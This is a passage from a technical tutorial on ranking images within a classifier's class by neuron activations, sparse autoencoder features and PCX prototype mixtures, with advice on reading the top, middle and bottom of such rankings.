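Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. Sorting images by that number is the same as sorting them by the projection of their activations onto a CAV that gives this neuron a weight of 1 and all others 0.

In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a filter as one neuron, so they have to reduce its grid of responses for each image to a single number before sorting the images. How they do this affects the order. Suppose a filter responds to stripes, and picture A gives the responses 9, 0, 0 and 0 while picture B gives 4, 4, 4 and 4. Sorting by the highest response puts A first because it has one boldly striped patch, while sorting by the sum puts B first, 16 to 9, because it is mildly striped all over.

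The last convolutional layer of the network VGG-16 has 512 filters, each of which gives a possible ranking. Most of these rankings will have little to do with any given class, so a user interested in zebras can start with the neurons that add most to the zebra logit.

### Sorting by a sparse feature

A neuron's top images don't always have an obvious common theme. In a well-known example given by Anthropic (2023), one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several unrelated features.

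A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called sparse features, most of which are zero for any one image. Its decoder rebuilds the activations from this list, and training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. In a top-k autoencoder, the encoder keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

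For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network represents stripes by the direction (1, 0), fur by (0, 1) and wheels by (0.6, 0.8). A striped deckchair has activations (3, 0) and a bicycle has (3, 4), so they tie when sorted by the first neuron. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions and keeps one feature per image rewrites the deckchair as 3 × stripes and the bicycle as 5 × wheels. The stripes feature is then 3 for the deckchair and 0 for the bicycle, which breaks the tie. However, a tiger with 3 of stripes and 4 of fur would also have activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder would rewrite it as 5 × wheels. Such errors should be rarer in layers with hundreds of neurons, but sparse features are still only a reconstruction of the activations, so they can be wrong.

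Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained top-k autoencoders on two ImageNet classifiers, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ResNet-50. They then used the features for a typicality score. They averaged the sparse features of each class's training images, took the cosine between that average and a new image's features, and repeated this at several layers:

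S(x) = average over layers of z·μ / (|z| |μ|)

Here z is the image's list of sparse features and μ is the average for the class the classifier predicts. Ranking the members of one class would instead use that class's average for every image. The score is the same cosine to a class centre used earlier, but computed on sparse features instead of the original activations.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested whether the score could tell ImageNet images from images in eight other collections. For the transformer, an ImageNet image scored higher than an outside image 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. For ResNet-50, the figures were 89.6% and 89.3%. On the hardest collection, SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble ImageNet's, the score's figures were only 72.6% for the transformer and 64.3% for ResNet-50. Ordering the images within a single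 class requires even finer distinctions, which this experiment doesn't test.

Their autoencoders were also not very sparse. In the transformer's later layers, 384 of the 2,048 features were active for each image. Detection improved as k rose, up to about 448. A researcher who wants to read the features one by one may prefer a much smaller k, even if detection gets worse.

### Naming a feature afterwards

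Neurons and sparse features don't come with names, so researchers commonly collect the images that activate a feature most and describe what they share. Karmacharya and colleagues automated this with GPT-5.5, a model that can read images. They say in the main text that they gave it the top 25 images for each feature, but the prompt in their appendix shows a grid of nine. The prompt also included sample answers such as "spiders on a spider web".

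GPT-5.5 checked the feature names by judging whether the names of an image's most active features suited the image. It accepted the names more often for ImageNet images than for images from other collections, and the gap was larger in later layers. Its instructions were to reject a name only if it clearly did not apply, so vague names could pass easily.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two general-purpose image encoders that turn pictures into activations without choosing a class. For each of 1,000 features, they selected five pairs of images that were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The model GPT-5.6-Terra then had to predict which image in each pair activated the feature more, using different kinds of evidence about the feature.

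They also tried a new kind of evidence, pictures of what changes when a feature becomes stronger or weaker. If a feature has activation z and decoder direction w, they change the activations h at the places where the feature is active to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

A γ of 2 doubles the feature and a γ of 0 removes it. A separate decoder then turns the changed activations into a picture. These are the results for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

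| Evidence given | North American birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Top and bottom images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

A description written from the top images predicted the order of similar bird photographs only 62.8% of the time. The top images often share several properties, and the description may name the wrong one. In one example, the top and bottom images suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with a feature for the tail's pose or for birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature was for colour.

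Adding images with low activations helped more than adding reconstructions did, and it takes almost no extra work. Reconstructions also don't always show the feature they are meant to show. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

A convincing name also doesn't prove that the network learned the feature. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. One way to check for this is to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the classifier. If the copy's top images are just as easy to name, the names probably reflect similarities between the pictures that any set of filters would pick up.

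### Do single neurons have one meaning?

Training a sparse autoencoder for every layer takes a lot of computation and is only worthwhile if the neurons are hard to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether they are, and much of the recent evidence comes from language models.

For image classifiers, the older evidence favours combinations of neurons over single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and split some polysemantic neurons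 into parts with clearer meanings.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the standard view of polysemantic neurons. Its author, Cammarata, helped to find the early examples and argues that researchers misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata traces one neuron's response to cats and cars to a V shape they share. If this is correct, pictures of V shapes on other objects should also rank high for that neuron.

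Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural components, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained one. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, and larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. The gain in interpretability is the most relevant result for ranking images, but it doesn't help with older classifiers, because later layers were still hard to interpret when the original architecture was retrained.

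The other recent studies concern language models:

- In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role or one dominant role, while some are genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier than Gu and colleagues' similar pairs.
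- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, in models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

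Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't mean that a neuron's top inputs will look alike. One of their neurons adds the word "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its output has one meaning, but a list of passages that activate it would seem to mix two topics. Similarly, an image neuron could have a consistent effect on the logits while its top images look unrelated.

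*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models to see how many neurons each needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron were easy to name, there would be more of them to read for each prediction.

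Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. A neuron that responds to cats in boxes and cats in buckets has one meaning if "cat in a container" counts as a single concept, and two if it doesn't. Cammarata acknowledges that the count depends on such choices, as do Tigges and colleagues. For a particular image classifier, the practical course is to sort images by how strongly they activate the neurons that matter most to a class, and to train an autoencoder if the top images for those neurons are still hard to explain.

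### Contributions to a prediction

Sorting by one feature at a time shows which images express it, but a classifier combines many features to recognise a class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced a method that ranks images by the whole combination. They call it PCX, short for prototypical concept-based explanations. It works on a classifier that is already trained, and it has six steps:

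1. Choose a layer and treat each of its neurons as a feature. Other directions, such as CAVs, would also work.
2. For every training image in a class, calculate how much each feature contributes to the class's logit.
3. Divide the contributions by the sum of their absolute values, so that they read as shares.
4. Fit a mixture of Gaussians, a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, to the class's lists of contributions.
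5. Treat each Gaussian as one typical way of recognising the class, and illustrate it with the images closest to its mean.
6. Score an image by the logarithm of the mixture's density at its own list of contributions.

In the last layer before the logits, a contribution is an activation times its weight. If three features contribute 4, 2 and −1 to a logit of 5, their shares are 0.57, 0.29 and −0.14. An image with contributions of 8, 4 and −2 has the same shares, so caricatures do not rank highest the way they do when images are sorted by logit.

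For earlier layers, Dreyer and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and received inputs of 6 and −2, the relevance splits in proportion to the inputs, into 6 and −2. A small constant ε prevents division by values near zero.

The density in step 4 is

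p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

where ν is the image's list of contributions, and λᵢ, μᵢ and Σᵢ are the weight, mean and covariance of group i. The covariance describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

With a mixture, the odd pillow no longer scores as typical just because it lies between two groups. Suppose bedding contributes about 0.5 to the logit for bed pillows and about 0.1 for couch pillows, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If the groups are equally large, an image where bedding contributes 0.5 has a log-likelihood of 1.4. An image at 0.3 is exactly at the class average, but its log-likelihood is −5.9 because it fits neither group.

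### Overused and underused features

To see why an image scores low, one can subtract the mean of the nearest group from the image's contributions:

Δ = ν − μ

Features with large positive differences are overused, and features with large negative differences are underused. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with a flamingo that was less red than usual, in a picture with more water than usual. With invented numbers for three of the layer's features, it might look like this:

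| Feature | Image | Group mean | Difference | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −2.5 |
| Red colour | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| Water | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.20 | +1.0 |

The small shortfall in feathers is the most unusual, even though water has the largest plain difference, because feathers contribute about the same amount to nearly every flamingo picture while water's contribution varies a great deal. If the three features vary independently, they lower the log-likelihood by half the sum of the squared values in the last column, (6.25 + 2.25 + 1)/2 = 4.75, and feathers account for about two thirds of this. The plain differences are easier to read, but they may not explain the rank.

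Dreyer and colleagues give examples of correctly labelled images with low scores. One ostrich stood behind a fence, and the fence contributed strongly to the prediction, while features for the shape of the head contributed less than usual. A bald eagle was an exhibit hanging in a room, so features for the usual surroundings and the yellow beak were missing. In a very blurry image of an ambulance, a blur feature contributed strongly.

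### Contributions compared with activations

A feature's activation measures how strongly it is present, and its contribution (activation times weight) measures how much it affects the logit. In a flamingo picture, a sky feature might have an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01, while a red feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. The sky then contributes only 0.1 to the logit and the red colour 3, but differences in the sky could still dominate a ranking based on activations.

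Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet with three convolutional networks. In one test they took eight classes from the same animal family, such as eight kinds of terrier, and used the fitted distributions to assign new images to their classes. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In another they measured how often an image from the eight classes got a higher likelihood than an image from other classes in the family (the AUC, where guessing gives 50%). The figures are averages over several layers, in the order VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0:

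| Measure | Contributions (LRP) | Highest activation | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the right class | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Detection of outliers | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |
| Effect of removing top features | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability of the groups | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |

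Contributions were much better than activations for separating classes and detecting outliers. Removing the features ranked most important by contribution also reduced the logit slightly more. Groups based on activations were mostly more stable when Dreyer and colleagues fitted them to different parts of the data. That may be partly because activations are spread fairly evenly over many neurons, which makes any two lists of them look similar.

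The advantage may be smaller within a single class. A contribution depends on the logit being explained, so two images with identical activations get different contributions if one is explained as a Norfolk terrier and the other as a Norwich terrier. Contributions computed for each image's predicted class therefore already contain the classifier's answer, which makes the classes easier to separate. This help disappears when all the images belong to one class and all the contributions are computed for its logit. The argument that contributions leave out irrelevant features still applies.

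Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether PCX could detect images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on images of 200 bird species, PCX reached an average AUC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the classifier's highest probability and 87.4% for energy, a score computed from all the logits. Energy did slightly better than PCX for networks trained on ImageNet (99.6% against 99.1%) and on CIFAR-10 (89.5% against 87.2%).

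These tests used only one Gaussian per class, so they don't show whether dividing a class into groups helps. Telling a bird from a photograph of a texture is much easier than saying which of two robins is less typical. The AUCs of 71% to 83% within animal families are a better guide to how well PCX handles fine distinctions.

### What the groups exposed in ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues usually fitted eight groups to a class and looked at the images closest to each mean. Some groups were ordinary varieties. Hens divided by colour into brown, white and black, and polar bears by setting, such as on ice or in water. Others revealed problems with the training data:

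- The class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, had groups of tigers.
- The class "passenger car", which means a railway carriage, included buses and cars.
- The class "tennis ball" had a group in which features for dogs contributed strongly, and another in which features for people did.
- The classes "milk can", "red-breasted merganser" and "Windsor tie" had groups in which a blur feature contributed strongly, because many of their training images had low resolution.

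The tigers probably entered the dataset because its makers collected images by searching for the class names. There were enough tigers to form groups of their own instead of being outliers, so a tiger near the centre of such a group gets a high log-likelihood and would rank as a typical tiger cat. Someone checking only the lowest-ranked images for label errors would miss it. Finding errors like this also requires looking at an image from every group.

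The same applied to one correctly labelled cat, asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. Its nearest group consisted of tigers. Compared with that group, features for cats and jaguar fur were overused, and a feature for cats' eyes was underused because the cat's eyes were closed.

The blur groups also explain a mistake by PCX. The classifier labelled a blurry photograph from LSUN, a collection of scenes, as "Windsor tie", and PCX counted it as a normal member of the class. Blur contributed strongly to the prediction, as it did for many of the training images, so the combination of features was typical even though the photograph had nothing to do with ties.

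Sorting images by probability would not have exposed some of these groups either. Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons, in which features for cats raised the "carton" logit. The classifier gave these images a high probability of "carton", so this sorting would place them among the typical cartons. They were outliers when ranked by log-likelihood under a single Gaussian. The most characteristic feature of the ordinary cartons was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture, so looking only at outliers would have missed it.

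### How many groups to use

The user chooses the number of groups, and this choice affects which images count as typical. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number for the "carton" class, images of cats in cartons went from being outliers to forming their own group. The log-likelihood of those images should then rise, although neither the images nor the classifier has changed.

Using more groups generally shows the class in more detail. With one group, boats spraying water represented the class "fireboat", but adding groups separated them from boats that were not spraying. "Space shuttle" divided into launches, landings and museum exhibits. Across 20 ImageNet classes, adding groups improved the assignment of images to classes and the detection of outliers, but made the groups less stable across different parts of the data.

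The number of images also limits how many groups can be used. The covariance matrix for VGG-16's 512 filters contains 131,328 separate numbers, and dividing 1,300 images into eight groups leaves about 160 images to estimate each matrix. With fewer images than features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the likelihood cannot be computed without a correction, such as adding a small constant to the variances or ignoring the correlations between features. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images and leave the automatic choice of the number of groups to future work.

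One way to choose the number of groups is to fit mixtures with one to ten groups on half of the images and compare their log-likelihoods on the other half. A group that also appears in a mixture fitted separately to the second half is less likely to be an accident of the sample. It also helps to keep the rankings from several mixtures. An image that ranks low with one group and high with eight is likely to belong to a small but consistent set, like the cats in cartons, while an image that ranks low every time is more likely to be a true oddity.

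## Reading the top, middle and bottom of a ranking

The twenty highest-scoring images in a class of 1,300 fit on one screen, but they are only 1.5% of the class. A description of what they have in common may not fit the other 1,280 images, so it may not explain the ranking as a whole.

### What the top images leave out

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to check a description of a neuron is to show people the images that activate it most and ask whether the description fits. The share of these images that fit is the description's recall. Suppose a feature is strongly active in 50 photographs, all of Dalmatians, and barely active in 300 photographs of other dogs. "Dalmatian" and "dog" both fit all 50 top images, so both have perfect recall. Recall therefore can't show that a description is too broad.

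Looking only at the top images can also lead to a description that is too narrow. If the first nine Dalmatians are all running on grass, a reader may settle on "Dalmatian running on grass" and miss that a Dalmatian asleep on a sofa scores almost as high. *CoSy* (2024) similarly warns that the most activating images may not represent a neuron's overall behaviour.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of neurons on images from the whole range of activations. They estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether people saw the described concept in the image. The most successful of five methods chooses the concept that best fits all of a neuron's activations. When estimated from human ratings only, the correlation for its descriptions averaged 0.18 for neurons in ResNet-50 and 0.15 for those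 in ViT-B/16, a transformer. Two methods based on language models averaged 0.16 and 0.12 for ResNet-50, and 0.07 and 0.09 for ViT-B/16.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language models did worse partly because they focused on the top images and described them too specifically. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways. Even the best correlations are low, so a single concept explained little of what these neurons do, although raters' mistakes also lowered the correlations.

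*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) seems to support using top images. For visual neurons, descriptions based on five of the top 20 images scored 0.160, compared with 0.140 for descriptions based on five random images. However, the test used five other images from the same top 20, so it only shows that top images help describe other top images. Random images are also a weak alternative, since most probably don't contain what the neuron responds to.

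### Sampling every tenth of the order

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue that a visual explanation should also make sense for images that are not extreme, and recommend showing one example from each tenth of the distribution. They studied how well filters in AlexNet pick out objects such as dogs and airplanes. For each picture, they measured how much the area where the filter was active overlapped the object's outline, then showed examples from the least overlap to the most. The active areas of the best single filter for an object made sense only in the higher tenths, while those of a weighted combination of filters made sense for most of the examples, even at the low end. The examples left out pictures with no overlap, which were common for single filters, so single filters were even less reliable than they appear in the examples.

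The top images can also fail to show the object that a filter is best at finding. Fong and Vedaldi picked out the filter whose active areas best matched the outlines of trains. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports that when pictures are ranked by how strongly they activate this filter, the first picture of a train is only 27th. Someone looking at just the top twenty would have no reason to think of trains.

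For a class of 1,300 images, a quick way to follow this advice is to look at the middle image of each tenth, at positions 65, 195, 325 and so on up to 1,235. Looking at several random images from each tenth is safer, because a single image may not represent its tenth.

Dividing the ranking into tenths works badly for a sparse feature. If the feature is active in only 65 of the 1,300 images, the lower nine tenths and half of the top tenth are all zeros. It is better to divide the 65 active images into bands by score and sample the zeros separately.

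The middle of a ranking is also harder to read than the ends. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were also extreme, people were right about 80% of the time for units in nine networks. Their accuracy fell sharply when the new images were less extreme. Telling the top from the bottom is therefore weak evidence of understanding the order in between.

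### A feature for tennis courts and tennis balls

The meaning of a ranking can also change between the middle and the top. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures that activated one sparse feature of the image encoder DINOv3 to different degrees. At moderate levels, the pictures showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At the highest levels, they consistently showed a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top pictures would call the feature "tennis ball" and might think an empty court in the middle of the ranking was a mistake.

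The example is suggestive, but it concerns one feature and uses generated images rather than photographs. The generator was steered towards a higher score, so its pictures show one way of reaching each level, and real photographs may reach it differently. The score also combined the feature's strongest local response (30%) with its average response over the picture (70%). A court can cover most of a picture, while a ball usually covers little of it, so a different mix might change the level at which balls start to dominate.

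To test whether the change is just a product of the generator, one could take 30 real photographs from each of several score bands and record whether each shows a court, a ball or both. If most photographs in the middle bands show a court without a ball and most in the top band show a ball, the generator is not the only cause.

Zhou and colleagues' method also suggests another way to sample a ranking. Their generator aims to produce an image x with a probability proportional to

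p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images, s(x) is its score, and β sets how strongly to favour high scores. One can choose real images from a list in the same way, giving each a weight of exp(βs). With β = 1, three images with scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a 9%, 24% and 67% chance of selection. With β = 0 the chances are equal, and with a very large β the top image is almost certain. A moderate β gives a sample that leans towards the top without a sharp cut-off. Zhou and colleagues warn that a large β leads back to the same few extreme images.

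### What the bottom images add

Gu and colleagues found that the language model was better at predicting which of two images activated a feature more when it was given bottom images as well as top ones. This held for both image encoders and all four datasets. Accuracy rose by 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points for birds and cars, where the differences between images are subtle, and by about 2 points for ImageNet. Adding edited reconstructions instead of bottom images changed accuracy by between −3.3 and +2.8 points.

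Gu and colleagues also tested whether a written description keeps this advantage. For 200 features of North American bird photographs in DINOv3, the model wrote one sentence from each set of images, then used only that sentence to judge five new pairs per feature:

| Evidence | Using the written sentence | Using the images |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
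| Top and bottom images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All of these | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Bottom images improved the sentences by 4.4 points, and reconstructions improved them by 1.8. Each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images helped when the model had the images (a gain of 3.5 points) but not when it had only the sentence. One sentence may be too short to describe everything the images show, so it is worth keeping example images next to a feature's name.

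The test used only pairs in which the weaker image's activation was at most 15% of the stronger one's, so the results don't show whether the descriptions can order images in the middle of the ranking. The results also depend on which features are tested. In another test with 200 bird features, top images alone gave 70.6%, compared with 63.4% in this one, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

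The pairs suggest that, in any ranking, it is useful to compare each top image with the most similar image that has a low score. If a robin on a branch ranks near the top and another robin on a similar branch ranks near the bottom, neither "robin" nor "branch" explains the difference.

### What a low score can mean

What the lowest-ranked images show depends partly on the score. Many networks replace a neuron's negative values with zero, so all the images the neuron doesn't respond to tie for last place, and the "bottom twenty" are an arbitrary choice among them. A logit or a projection onto a concept activation vector can go below zero, so the lowest images may contain something that lowers the score.

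There is also no standard cut-off for a "low" activation. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes several attempts. One counted every image with an activation below half of the neuron's maximum as low, and another counted only images with an activation of exactly zero. The reported study counted images at or below a fifth of the maximum as low and images at or above four fifths as high. If the maximum is 10, an image with an activation of 4 is low by the first rule but not by the other two.

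A low-ranked image has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Typical appearance of the images | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | Little in common except what is missing | Do they score about the same as random images without the concept? |
| An opposing feature is present | They resemble one another | Do new images with that feature score lower than random images without the concept? |
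| The label is wrong | Clear pictures of something else | Does a reader who can't see the label choose another class? |
| The object is small or hidden | The right object, far away or partly covered | Does the score rise when the object is larger or fully visible? |
| The image belongs to a rare subgroup | Clear, correctly labelled and unusual | Do other images of the same kind also score low? |

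One needs neutral images to tell whether the images at the bottom of a ranking contain an opposing feature or merely lack the one being ranked. Suppose striped images have an average projection of 5 onto a CAV for stripes, and plain images average 0. If the bottom images are dotted and average −4, the dots lower the score below what a lack of stripes would give, perhaps because the comparison images used to make the CAV were dotted.

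The low end of a ranking can have a meaning of its own, as it does for neurons in the brain. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used models that predict how neurons in the visual cortex of macaques respond to images. For each neuron, they took the 15 images with the lowest predicted response from 1.2 million ImageNet images, had a language model describe what might suppress the neuron, and generated new images from the description. For 97.6% of the neurons in area V4, the new images brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile for natural images. In V1, an earlier area, this worked for only 56%, possibly because simple patterns are hard to put into words. These results are for predicted responses of neurons, not for a classifier, but the same test is easy to run on a classifier by describing the bottom images, collecting or generating new images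 that fit the description, and checking whether they score low too.

Wrong labels are easier to spot when the person checking an image chooses from options such as "sofa, pillow or neither" without seeing its label. Someone who knows that the label is "pillow" may find a pillow in a picture of a sofa.

Small objects are difficult because a network's later layers have coarse grids. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions, so an object that fills 1% of the picture covers fewer than two of them. Cropping an image to enlarge the object can test whether size explains a low rank, but it also removes background, which could change the score. A useful control is to shrink the object in some high-ranked images to the same size and leave the background unchanged. If their scores fall just as low, size is enough to explain the low rank.

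To check whether a low-ranked image belongs to a rare subgroup, one can search the whole class for images with similar activations. A pillow seen from below may seem to be the only one of its kind until the search finds eleven more. Scores from several models can also help separate rare subgroups from memorised exceptions. An image can rank low for more than one reason, so finding a wrong label, for example, doesn't rule out the other explanations.

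### The reader's own mistakes

Near-duplicates make a pattern look better supported than it is. If twelve of the top twenty basketball photographs come from one game and the other eight each come from a different game, the reader has only nine independent examples, and the red shirts in those twelve photographs count as one observation. Grouping similar images first and showing one from each group avoids this, as long as the reader also records the size of each group.

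A related mistake is to name a pattern before looking at random images from the class. If 60% of basketball photographs show a player, the chance that all nine top images show one by luck is 1%. But a reader may notice any of dozens of properties, such as players, wooden floors, crowds or artificial light. With 50 unrelated properties, each present in 60% of the class, the chance that all nine images share at least one is 40%. A pattern found in one set of images therefore needs to be checked on another set.

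Readers can also accept example images that misrepresent something. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, the snippets could match it or differ from it in several ways:

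| Snippets | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People with similar clothes, away from tracks | 31.9 |

Participants reacted strongly when the snippets got the place wrong. But they rated snippets that consistently showed the wrong action about the same as snippets that showed various actions. They may have noticed the wrong action and thought it unimportant, since the question was how well the AI had done its job. Their own labels for the snippets suggest that many paid little attention to actions. When the action was consistently wrong, only 35% of the labels mentioned any action, while 96% mentioned where people were relative to the tracks.

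A reader of a ranking could overlook a consistent detail in the same way, for example that every dog at the top is lying down. Asking separately about the object, its pose and its background makes this less likely. Hiding the classifier's answer is also wise. In Müller's study, when the AI judged a scene dangerous and showed matching snippets, people who agreed with the decision gave the AI an average rating of 90.8, while people who disagreed gave it 40.7. The rating was meant to cover the decision as well as the snippets, so some difference was to be expected, but a reader judging only the images doesn't need to see the decision.

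### An inspection protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. The numbers suit a class of about 1,300 images.

1. Group near-duplicates and keep one image from each group.
2. Look at 20 random images from the class, without their ranks, and note what is common.
3. Look at the top ten, the bottom ten and two random images from each tenth, this time with their ranks.
4. Write down no more than three possible patterns as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a player visible?", and say where in the ranking "yes" should be most common.
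5. Draw 90 images that nobody has looked at yet: 25 from the top tenth, 25 from the bottom tenth and five from each of the eight tenths in between.
6. Shuffle them and hide the ranks, scores and predicted labels. Add five images with obvious answers to check that readers are paying attention.
7. Have two people answer the questions separately. The second reader should not have seen the earlier images or know what the first reader expects.
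8. Look at the disagreements, then reveal the ranks and compare the share of "yes" answers in the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth.
9. Go through the low-ranked images with the five explanations in mind.

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same numbers, ninety images and two readers, for each description, at a cost of $0.72. They found that random samples often contain no examples of a rare concept. Choosing more of the images likely to be informative, and correcting for this afterwards, reduced the number of ratings they needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 30.

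The larger samples at the ends serve a similar purpose. If a rare subgroup has 13 members, all in the bottom tenth, a sample of five from that tenth would include none of them 59% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of 25.

The sample over-represents the ends of the ranking, so to estimate a share for the whole class, weight each group by its share of the class. Suppose players appear in 20 of the 25 top images, 28 of the 40 middle images and 5 of the 25 bottom images. That is 59% of the sample, but the estimate for the class is 0.1 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 66%. The difference between 80% at the top and 70% in the middle has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The drop to 20% at the bottom is much too large to be chance.

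Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their online raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If two readers make independent mistakes at that rate, they agree on only 77% of the images. Agreement well below this probably means that the question is unclear and needs to be reworded and tested on a new sample.

Readers' mistakes matter most when a pattern is rare. If 1% of images contain a whistle and readers are wrong 13% of the time, an image that one reader marks "yes" has only a 6% chance of containing a whistle. If both readers mark it "yes", the chance is 31%. Someone should therefore check every "yes" for a rare pattern more closely before counting it.

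A version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task can test whether the readers have understood the order as a whole. A reader studies nine high-ranked and nine low-ranked images, then picks the higher-ranked image in each of 40 new pairs. In some pairs, the two images come from neighbouring tenths of the ranking. A reader who guesses has a 4% chance of getting 26 or more right. If the reader does well on pairs from opposite ends but no better than chance on pairs from the middle, the description should be limited to the ends.

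## Testing whether a pattern in the ranking belongs to the classifier

In one ranking of ImageNet's "basketball" class, most of the typical photographs show a Black person and few of the atypical ones do. Stock and Cisse took this as a sign that the classifier had learned a biased idea of basketball. Supporting that claim requires comparing these photographs with the whole class, estimating the uncertainty, and testing the classifier on images that differ in skin colour and little else.

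### The two ends and the whole class

Stock and Cisse chose the prototypes and criticisms by their count of steps to the decision boundary. These are the shares of images that show at least one Black or white person:

| | All training images | Prototypes | Criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black person | 53% | 78% | about 20% |
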